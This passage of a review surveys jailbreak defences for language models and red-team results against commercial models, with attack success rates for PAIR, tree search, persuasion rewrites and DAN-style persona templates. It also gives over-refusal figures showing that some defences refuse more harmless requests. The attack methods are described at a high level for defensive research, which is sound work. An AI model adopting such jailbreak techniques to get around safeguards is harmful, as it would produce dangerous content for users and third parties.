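for an answer of T tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gives each token a probability of about one half on average. On harmful answers to the unseen questions, Llama's perplexity was 1.71 before safety training, 1.74 after refusal training and about 589,000 after unlearning. Refusal training had left the harmful answer as probable as ever once the model got past the refusal.

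The perplexity figures probably overstate how far the training's effect spreads. The same unsafeguarded model wrote the harmful answers for both training and testing, so the trained models may partly have unlearned that model's writing style. This can't explain the low attack success rates, because the judge rated the trained models' own answers. The clusters are weaker evidence, since they come from a two-dimensional picture of activations with thousands of dimensions.

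The training suppresses harmful uses of knowledge more than it deletes the knowledge itself. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions close to the unlearned material, such as how a city's water supply works. After unlearning, Llama gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%.

### Where unlearning fails

PAIR rewrites its prompt in response to the defended model, and it still succeeded on 15% of questions on Llama and 26% on Mistral. Many of the failures were requests for persuasive writing, such as an article denying the scale of a genocide. Two sets of bomb instructions overlap heavily, but two such articles can use entirely different arguments, so unlearning one has little effect on the other. In a further test on 240 questions in 16 risk categories, the method was weak on discrimination, hate speech, and requests whose harm depends on context. New personas may therefore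 succeed in getting propaganda even if they fail to get weapons instructions.

The increase in over-refusal varied too much between models to summarize in one figure. Unlearning raised it from 2.8% to 7.2% on Mistral and from 4.0% to 29.6% on Llama. Circuit breakers raised it far less on Llama, but that model tended to answer jailbreaks with strings of nonsense. These XSTest figures don't measure whether the models would refuse a harmless role-play.

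Earlier safety training also complicates the comparison, as it does in every experiment of this kind. Zhang and colleagues kept persona prompts out of their own training data, but Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests, and the ten jailbreaks come from papers published in 2023 and 2024. The new training may have restored protection that Meta had built with persona prompts. Mistral is the better test because it began with little safety training, and its results were nearly as good.

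### Fifteen plain requests

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, ran the control more directly by changing only the kind of harmful prompt in the training data. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It picks 20% of the heads and multiplies the output of each by

α = exp( λ · tanh(s) ), with λ = log 5

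where s is a score that the method computes from the head's own activations at that token. The factor is always between 1/5 and 5, so the method can turn a head down or up but can't change what it represents. Training chooses the heads and the scoring rule together, to make refusals more probable after harmful prompts and the model's usual answers more probable after harmless ones.

Each training set had 15 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones. In separate runs, the harmful prompts were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, requests with machine-optimised strings (an attack called GCG), or five of each. Obidov and colleagues then tested five models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on 235 prompts from each of nine attack types. The table shows the share of attacks rejected, averaged over the five models. The human-written column and the first row are calculated from their results for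 each model.

| Harmful prompts in training | Rejected, all nine types | Rejected, human-written jailbreaks | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.21% | 57.2% | 8.64% |
| Plain requests | 96.44% | 94.4% | 10.32% |
| Optimised strings | 97.18% | 93.7% | 11.44% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.32% | 98.9% | 11.12% |
| Five of each | 96.58% | 88.7% | 10.08% |

In the first column, which averages over nine attack types, fifteen plain requests raised the rejection rate by 25 points, and replacing them with human-written jailbreaks added less than two more. However, this average mostly reflects attacks that use optimised strings, which are six of the nine types. Human-written jailbreaks make up only a ninth of it.

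Training on plain requests looks weaker in the human-written column, where 5.6% of the jailbreaks still got through, compared with 1.1% after training on other human-written jailbreaks. On OpenChat 3.5, the weakest model here, 35 of 235 prompts got through after training on plain requests and 10 after training on human-written jailbreaks. Plain requests removed most of the problem, and human-written jailbreaks removed about four fifths of what was left.

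The advantage of the collected prompts may be inflated, though. The training and test prompts differ but come from the same benchmarks, and Obidov and colleagues don't say whether a jailbreak template could appear in both with a different request. If one could, part of the gain reflects only step 1 on the novelty scale.

Surprisingly, the models rejected fewer human-written jailbreaks overall after training on the mixture than after training on plain requests only, even though the mixture included five human-written jailbreaks. DeepSeek 7B (72.8% with the mixture, 93.2% with plain requests) and OpenChat (74.0% and 85.1%) account for the whole gap, and the other three models did slightly better with the mixture. With so few examples, the choice of prompts can matter as much as their type, so differences of a few points in this table are weak evidence.

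Obidov and colleagues also don't list the human-written jailbreaks they used or say what share of them assigns the model a character. The harmful prompts come from four public benchmarks: WildJailbreak, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmBench. Some of the jailbreaks may not be human-written, since language models wrote WildJailbreak's jailbreak-styled prompts. The 94.4% therefore covers a mixed set of jailbreak scripts, and the rate for personas could be higher or lower.

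All four runs refused about 10% to 11% of XSTest, up from 8.64%. The increase is small, but XSTest didn't detect that Jiang and colleagues' models over-refused harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, so these results have the same gap as Zhang and colleagues'. Training on human-written jailbreaks paired with plain harmless requests encourages this kind of over-refusal, while training on plain requests alone shouldn't. This could be the best argument for leaving persona prompts out, but the experiment doesn't test it.

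Ordinary fine-tuning on the same small mixed dataset did much worse. The models rejected 96.14% of attacks but gave helpful answers to only 24.64% of ordinary requests, so the training had either mostly taught them to refuse or damaged them.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

In their test of the nine attack types, Obidov and colleagues appear to have reused PAIR prompts written against the undefended models. After training on plain requests, the models let through 6.2% of these prompts on average. When the researchers ran PAIR directly against the defended models, again trained on 15 plain harmful requests, its success rate rose to 18.5%, compared with 51.1% without any defence.

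| Model | PAIR succeeds, no defence | PAIR succeeds, reused prompts | PAIR succeeds, adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 69.8% | 10.6% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 52.8% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.1% | 2.6% | 10.6% |

On Llama, the adaptive attack was about 13 times as successful as the reused prompts, and its success rate fell by only a quarter from its original level. PAIR can generate any character, so its adapted success rate is a better guide to how well new personas would work than the headline average. Obidov and colleagues don't report the same test for the models trained on human-written jailbreaks, so it is unclear from these results whether training on collected prompts would have protected better.

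AttentionSwitch's inventors also ran these tests themselves, and rival methods did poorly. ASGuard, a published defence that also rescales attention heads, raised DeepSeek's rejection rate only from 61.70% to 62.13% with 30 training examples. That may reflect the tiny dataset more than ASGuard's quality, but a defence often looks weaker in somebody else's experiment, and this report covers no independent test of AttentionSwitch.

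### Perturbing activations instead of collecting prompts

Adversarial training needs attacks to train on, and there are too many possible personas to collect them all. But a persona can only affect the answer through the model's activations. Latent adversarial training perturbs these activations directly, so it doesn't need persona prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) is an early application of this method to jailbreaks.

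Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, set out the general method. The model reads a plain harmful request x, and at some layer its activation is h. An inner step looks for a small vector ε that makes a particular harmful answer as probable as possible:

h′ = h + λ · ε/‖ε‖, with ε chosen to maximise log π(y⁻ | x, h′)

The strength λ limits how far the activation can move. An outer step then trains the model to refuse while the disturbance is in place, by minimising −log π(y⁺ | x, h′), and the two steps repeat. This is ordinary adversarial training, except that the attacker searches over vectors instead of prompts. Vectors are much easier to search because the gradient directly gives the direction to push. Whether the training covers a new persona depends on whether that persona moves the activations in a way already tried during the search.

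Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, presented at ICLR, removed the search altogether. They compute the refusal feature, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones:

r = mean of h over harmful requests − mean of h over harmless requests

During training, they subtract r from the activations on a harmful request with probability p and train the model to refuse anyway:

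L = − p · log π(y⁺ | x, h − r) − (1 − p) · log π(y⁺ | x, h) − log π(y | harmless x)

The model has to refuse without the signal it normally relies on, so it must find other evidence of harm in the request. Because training changes the activations, r is recomputed every four steps.

Yu and colleagues chose this disturbance because jailbreaks seem to cause it. On three open models, four kinds of successful attack, including a fixed set of human-written templates, moved the activations in roughly the opposite direction to r. When they restored the feature to its usual value for harmful requests, nearly all the attacks stopped working. They conclude that the attacks share one mechanism, but evidence from other models doesn't support so strong a claim. Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed to transfer from one attack to another, and Chua and colleagues found that PAIR could succeed while the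 refusal signal was still active. The groups measure their signals differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The training data had 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 questions from XSTest. The refusal training baseline used the same data without the disturbance. The attack success rates (ASR) are averages over three judges.

| Model | Training | ASR, human-written jailbreaks | ASR, PAIR | Over-refusal |
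|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 7.1% | 29.9% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | 7.2% | 29.1% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 6.3% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal-feature training | 5.5% | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 72.9% | 69.7% | 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training | 15.3% | 43.4% | 11.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal-feature training | 6.5% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
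| Gemma 7B | None added | 26.2% | 38.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 7B | Refusal training | 9.9% | 29.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Refusal-feature training | 9.9% | 8.8% | 11.3% |

Against human-written jailbreaks, plain refusal training produced most of the drop in ASR on Gemma and Mistral. On Gemma, it brought the ASR down to 9.9%, and disturbing the refusal feature added nothing. On Mistral, it removed 58 of the 73 points, and the disturbance removed another 9. Against PAIR, refusal training did little on two of the three models, while the disturbance cut the remaining ASR by half or more on all three. Ordinary training on many plain requests can therefore stop a good share of old templates, but perturbing the activations matters more when the attacker can respond.

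Over-refusal barely changed, but the test contained 100 XSTest questions and the training data contained the other 150, so this is close to an in-distribution result.

The method also needed only 1.5 times as many forward passes as refusal training, compared with 11 times for latent adversarial training and 2,566 times for R2D2, which searches for optimised strings throughout training. Some attacks still worked when they pushed the model into Italian or broad slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that the English instructions they used to compute the refusal feature were too uniform. A persona that speaks in dialect might work for the same reason.

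### Simulating jailbreaks that nobody has written

*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) first shows how heavily a defence can depend on the attacks used to train it. The researchers trained AlphaSteer, an existing method that corrects a model's activations while it runs, on Mistral 7B with one, two, three and then all six attack families. The figures are StrongREJECT scores, which grade how harmful the answers are, so lower is better.

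| Families in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

This test left whole attack families out of training, which Peng and colleagues' benchmark did not do. Each family's score hardly moved until that family joined the training data, then dropped sharply. PAIR's score went from 38.5 to 35.7 while two other families were added, then fell to 7.8 once the training included all six. The test covers only one steering method on one model, but it gives about the clearest evidence in these experiments of learning attack by attack.

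Their alternative uses no jailbreaks. It starts from the activations of plain harmful requests that the model refuses, and has two alternating steps:

1. Find a set of directions that, when added at an early layer, cause large changes at a later layer that are consistent across requests and different from each other. Add them to the refused requests to simulate a jailbroken state: h_adv = h + R · v, where v is a direction and R is its strength.
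2. Train a small network f that gives each activation a score, so that moving uphill on f leads from the simulated jailbroken states towards refusal. On harmless requests, the training keeps f nearly flat.

While the model runs, the defence moves each activation a few steps up the gradient of f, h ← h + η · ∇f(h), with a fixed step size η. Where f is flat, the activation barely changes, so harmless requests should pass unchanged. The next round is a search for directions that the current f handles badly.

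The simulated states resemble successful jailbreaks, even though the method was given no information about what jailbreaks look like. Of 128 directions, an average of 62 per request made Llama 3 8B give a harmful answer, and an average of 94 did so on Mistral.

*Steering Beyond the Support* reports an attack success rate mostly below 5% across three models and six attack families. During training, the simulated states covered a growing share of the activation space that real jailbreaks occupy. If personas shift activations along only a few directions, as Lu and colleagues and Cao found, a broad enough set of simulated shifts should include the ones personas cause. But the six families don't include a separate set of hand-written personas, so this remains a prediction.

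*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, from the same group, applies the idea to fine-tuning the model itself. It criticises earlier latent training for using a single disturbance at a time, which tends to produce one kind of harmful answer, usually direct compliance, when real jailbreaks also produce role-play, hypothetical scenarios and code. The new method searches for K disturbances together. If cₖ is the average shift that disturbance k causes at a deeper layer, it maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix

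C = [c₁, …, c_K]

This number is higher when the shifts are larger and their directions differ more. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of about 1.41, and two at right angles give 2. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under every disturbance and to answer harmless ones as it did originally. The authors report better robustness on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without excessive refusals. Their over-refusal test uses harmless requests on topics close to harmful ones, so, like XSTest, it would not detect a model that refuses anything written as role-play.

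One group in Sydney developed both methods, and its models are small. Yu and colleagues' comparison is more useful here because they tested a latent-trained Llama that other researchers had released. That model resisted PAIR better than the original Llama did, but not as well as Yu and colleagues' own method. It resisted human-written jailbreaks about as well as the original.

### Ranking instructions by their source

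In 2024, OpenAI tried a different way to train without jailbreak collections. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, describes training a model to give priority to the developer's system prompt, then to the user, then to outside text such as web pages, and to ignore lower-ranked instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones. OpenAI reported that this made the model more resistant even to types of attack absent from the training data.

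This fits the DAN prompts well, because they openly tell the model to drop its rules, and a user has no authority to do that. It also lets a developer allow a persona in the system prompt while distrusting the same persona from a user. It should help less with a character who never mentions the rules. If a user asks for a scene in which a chemist explains her work to an apprentice, the request doesn't conflict with the developer's instructions, and the model still has to notice what the chemist would be explaining.

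## Newly written personas against current commercial models

Most experiments so far used small open models, because researchers can retrain them and inspect their activations. The companies that make large commercial models have more data, more computing power and several years of persona prompts to train on. If refusal training on known personas generalises anywhere, it should generalise in their models.

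Old persona scripts now fail almost every time on the best-defended commercial models, but prompts that an attacking program writes from scratch still get some harmful answers. How often these prompts succeed varies widely between models, and a newer model isn't always safer. The public tests mix new personas with other kinds of new prompts, so any figure for personas alone is an inference.

### Old templates and new prompts

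The most detailed outside test is Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco attacked three models from Anthropic, the company behind Claude: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the last of which came out in September 2026. The test used 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of attack:

- **Fixed templates.** Six ready-made wrappers, one of them a DAN-style role-play. The others include encodings and an encyclopedia frame.
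- **Persuasion.** An attacking model rewrites each request once, using means such as role-play, authority or a hypothetical case. It never sees a reply.
- **PAIR.** The attacking model reads each refusal and revises its prompt.
- **Tree search.** The attacking model grows several versions of a prompt and drops the weak ones.

Only the last two are adaptive. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

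| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates worked 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. Even if all of these successes came from the DAN-style template, its ASR would be only 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. In 2023, DAN and related prompts had a mean ASR of 68.5% on GPT-3.5. The gap is too large to be explained by differences in the questions and judges.

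The persuasion prompts also had just one attempt per request, yet they succeeded about 18 times as often as the fixed templates on Opus 4.8 and 12 times as often on Fable 5. Each was newly written for its request, but that may not fully explain the difference, because the persuasion prompts also gave plausible reasons for asking, while several of the templates only disguise the wording.

The tree search results support the same conclusion. On both Fable models, about half of the successes came at the first step, when the attacking model wrote several prompts but had no earlier refusal to learn from. Much of the "adaptive" attack's success in this test therefore seems to come from newly written prompts and a few extra tries.

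### A newer model that did worse

Fable 5.1 had the highest attack success rate on the two attacks tested on all three models, at 8.19%, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. About two thirds of the gap between the two Fable models comes from the persuasion prompts, which succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

Part of that rise may come from the attacker, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 in a later round with a newer attacking model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the ASR about equally for every kind of attack, which didn't happen. That argument is not very strong, because a one-shot prompt depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a search can make up for weak writing with more attempts. Rerunning Fable 5 against the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done that.

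Opus 4.8 returned text in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates using only the attempts that got an answer.

| Attack, answered attempts only | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage disappears under tree search, but the gap remains under persuasion. However, the recalculation compares the models on different sets of requests, and if a model returns nothing to the most dangerous ones, the requests it does answer are milder.

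The three models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests, with an ASR of 26.7% on phishing and ransomware, where the Fable models were close to zero. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%), where a believable profession or story can make the question seem legitimate. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation (21.7%). Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the ASR on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while most other categories got worse. A persona that fails on one version may well work on the next, as Chang and colleagues found with much smaller models.

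Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's confirmed failures and found that about a fifth began with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the harmful content. A judge who reads only the opening would count these answers as safe.

Opus 4.8 would have come out slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if two votes out of five had been enough to count an attack as successful. The 7,826 requests range from child abuse to copyright and legal advice, so an average ASR is a poor measure of serious harm. Because all the requests are harmful, the test can't show whether Fable 5 resisted persuasion by recognising harm or by refusing anything that resembled role-play.

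### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

A system card is a developer's description of a model's safety tests at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two jailbreak tests that are unusually relevant to generalisation. OpenAI ran both on the model alone, without the product's protective filters.

The first test uses a fixed set of prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics, written by attacking models that were instructed to break earlier GPT models. For half of the prompts, OpenAI used an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data. That half is around step 4 on the novelty scale, a prompt from a different source, although two attackers from the same company may write alike.

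OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra on this test and much lower ones for its predecessors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also notes that the comparison favors Astra because the prompts were designed to jailbreak older models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the card, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Some of that difference would probably have appeared with any new model, even one without better training.

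The second test is adaptive. The attackers hold a conversation over several turns, read the answers and change their approach. OpenAI again kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of passing would be

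Pr(pass) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the model passes 99% of the time against one attempt and 37% of the time against 100. Requiring the model to withstand every attempt is a far stricter standard than an average over a fixed set. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models by this measure too and calls the result "promising evidence of robustness generalization". It is better evidence than the fixed test provides, since both the attackers and their prompts were new to the model.

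Neither test has separate results for role-play. The closest test is OpenAI's instruction hierarchy test, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, much as DAN prompts do. Astra resisted 99.99% of those attempts. But OpenAI builds that test with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses in adversarial training, so the result is closer to a test on known attacks.

OpenAI's red-teaming of the whole system, filters included, gives the clearest picture of how protection changes with novelty. For cybersecurity, the company tried jailbreaks of three degrees of newness:

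| Jailbreaks tried on Astra with its safeguards | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Previously reported ones | No qualifying exploit on OpenAI's benchmark |
| Systematic variations of established ones | No successful exploit on the benchmark |
| Newly discovered techniques | Some got help with developing exploits |

OpenAI then added protections against the new jailbreaks. The pattern matches Peng and colleagues' results on variants and Chen and colleagues' on an unfamiliar attack. The new jailbreaks were easier to find than they would be for an outsider, because the red-teamers could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. They also had far more computing power, with one measured part of the automated search using about 200,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 23 years on a single chip. Four private red-teaming companies, which had less access, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's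 criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock something OpenAI's policies block, and OpenAI also considered how much it weakened the model's abilities.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%. OpenAI reports fewer unnecessary refusals across its general tests. These figures don't measure how Astra responds to a harmless story or game written in the style of a jailbreak.

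### How much effort a success takes

Success rates depend on how hard the attacker tries, so several testers now measure the effort a jailbreak takes instead. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, in every system it had tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

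*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. All four models were on the market at about the same time, and their developers could have read the same public jailbreaks, so the age of persona prompts alone does not determine how well a product resists new attacks.

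Franco's and FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 differ because they tested different subjects. Franco's tree search broke the model on 5% of requests, but the failures were in areas such as misinformation, which FAR.AI didn't test. Across the persuasion and tree search attacks, Fable 5 gave harmful answers to only 0.28% of Franco's cybersecurity requests.

Developers report attackers' effort in different ways, which makes their models hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts by an attacker that learns as it goes. For Astra, OpenAI cites an outside prompt-injection test by Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions. Gray Swan used a fixed set of 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions, without adapting them to Astra, and allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt worked in 8.5%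 of cases on Astra and 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft of a shared scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scale rates a cybersecurity jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The last two would be useful for personas, since a character that took an expert a week to write is a smaller problem than one that anybody could improvise, even if both work equally well.

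All these results will age quickly. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, which covers Gray Swan's latest comparison, already lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It also reports wide differences between models on a test of instructions planted in prompts to change a model's behaviour, where attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

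### Have newer models faced generated personas?

Researchers have generated personas automatically since at least 2023, when Rusheb Shah and colleagues reported that such personas raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.5%. In July 2025, a group led by Zheng Zhang reported that automatically generated personas cut GPT-4o's refusal rate on one benchmark from 99.2% to 0.8%.

None of the 2026 tests described here repeats either study on a newer model. Franco's persuasion prompts are the closest substitute, since some of them use role-play, and they got harmful answers 0.4% to 7.6% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 99%, because Zhang's group counted missing refusals, and an answer that doesn't refuse can still be useless. Zhang's group also searched for effective personas, while Franco's attacker wrote only one prompt per request.

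Repeating the 2025 study on GPT-6 Astra could mean reusing its published personas, which OpenAI may have trained on, or running the search again with Astra as the target to find new ones. The difference can be large. On Llama, the personas that Li and colleagues evolved for that model worked about twice as often as those from another search.

The same problem affects defences in general. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) reported that adaptive attacks overcame 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the ASR originally reported for most was near zero. Those were mainly research defences, not complete products. Adaptive tests on commercial models are similar but often less intensive. Franco's tree search, for example, ran for at most three rounds, so its result of 5% to 9% is better read as what a low-effort automated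 attack achieves than as an upper bound.

### What developers say about training on jailbreaks

Developers have long said they train on the jailbreaks they discover. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta listed personas and role-play among its red team's techniques and wrote that it used the findings in its benchmarks and safety training data. Researchers later tested Llama 3.1 8B, one of the resulting models, without any filter. Before Li and colleagues trained it further, it gave harmful answers more than twice as often under newly evolved personas as under the old DAN prompts. The requests differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result is consistent with the model having learned to resist older personas better than new ones.

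OpenAI has since automated the process. It trained GPT-Red to attack its models, then used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI writes that this made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on an older GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement, but it was measured against the same attacker that supplied the training data, and the strongest attacks could still have worked up to about one time in five. The Astra tests address the first weakness by using held-out attackers.

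OpenAI says it trained Astra adversarially against potential jailbreaks and improved its training on the boundaries where earlier models were weak, for both refusal and over-refusal. Anthropic writes in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that it similarly updated its multi-turn tests to follow new adversarial behaviour, and that Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6.

These statements show that developers routinely find jailbreaks and train models on them. They don't cover how many personas the models were trained on, how varied those personas were, or how a model trained without them would have behaved.

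### Why a product test can't isolate persona training

When a commercial chatbot refuses a new persona, the refusal may have nothing to do with persona training. Astra's safeguards include a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, another that flags sensitive topics, and a separate reasoning model that can block an answer. If filters miss a share m of the harmful answers that the model would otherwise give, and the model alone has an ASR of a, then the user sees

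ASR of the product = m · a

If a model complies with 40% of new personas and the product's filters miss 5% of those answers, the product has an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%. A model that complies with only 2% and has no filters has the same ASR. An outside tester can't tell the two apart, even though the second model's training generalizes much better to new personas.

A failure is just as ambiguous. One prompt got past every layer, but the persona training may still have stopped many similar ones.

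Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as one of two configurations of a single model. The other, Mythos 5.1, has a different level of safeguards, and Fable 5.1 has additional ones that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's low ASR on Franco's cybersecurity requests (1.17%) may therefore reflect those safeguards more than its training. The empty replies in Franco's results are ambiguous for the same reason, since they could have come from a filter as easily as from the model. Running the same new personas on both configurations would measure what the extra safeguards add, but not what persona training adds.

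Comparisons between companies can also mix the effects of training and safety filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index, published in December, that combines refusal of harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones, and includes a test of common adversarial techniques. The company, which benchmarks AI models, tests closed models through their makers' own services and open models locally, without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to simulate what a motivated attacker would meet, but if a closed model scores higher than an open one, the difference could come from the training, the filters or both.

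The developer can switch the filters off, as OpenAI did for its jailbreak tests, but other factors can still affect the results. OpenAI credits reasoning with helping its models follow safety policies and resist attempts to bypass them. Astra also differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in its pretraining data and many other respects, so its better jailbreak scores can't be attributed to adversarial training alone. OpenAI also applies a more cautious refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, so a tester who sends thousands of harmful requests from one account might measure that boundary instead of the ordinary one.

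To isolate the effect of training on known persona jailbreaks, a developer would need to train the same model twice, with and without those jailbreaks in the data, and test both versions on personas written afterwards by people who hadn't seen that data. The developer would turn the filters off and include harmless role-play in the test. Outsiders can run this experiment on small open models, as Li and colleagues partly did, but only the developer can run it on a commercial model.
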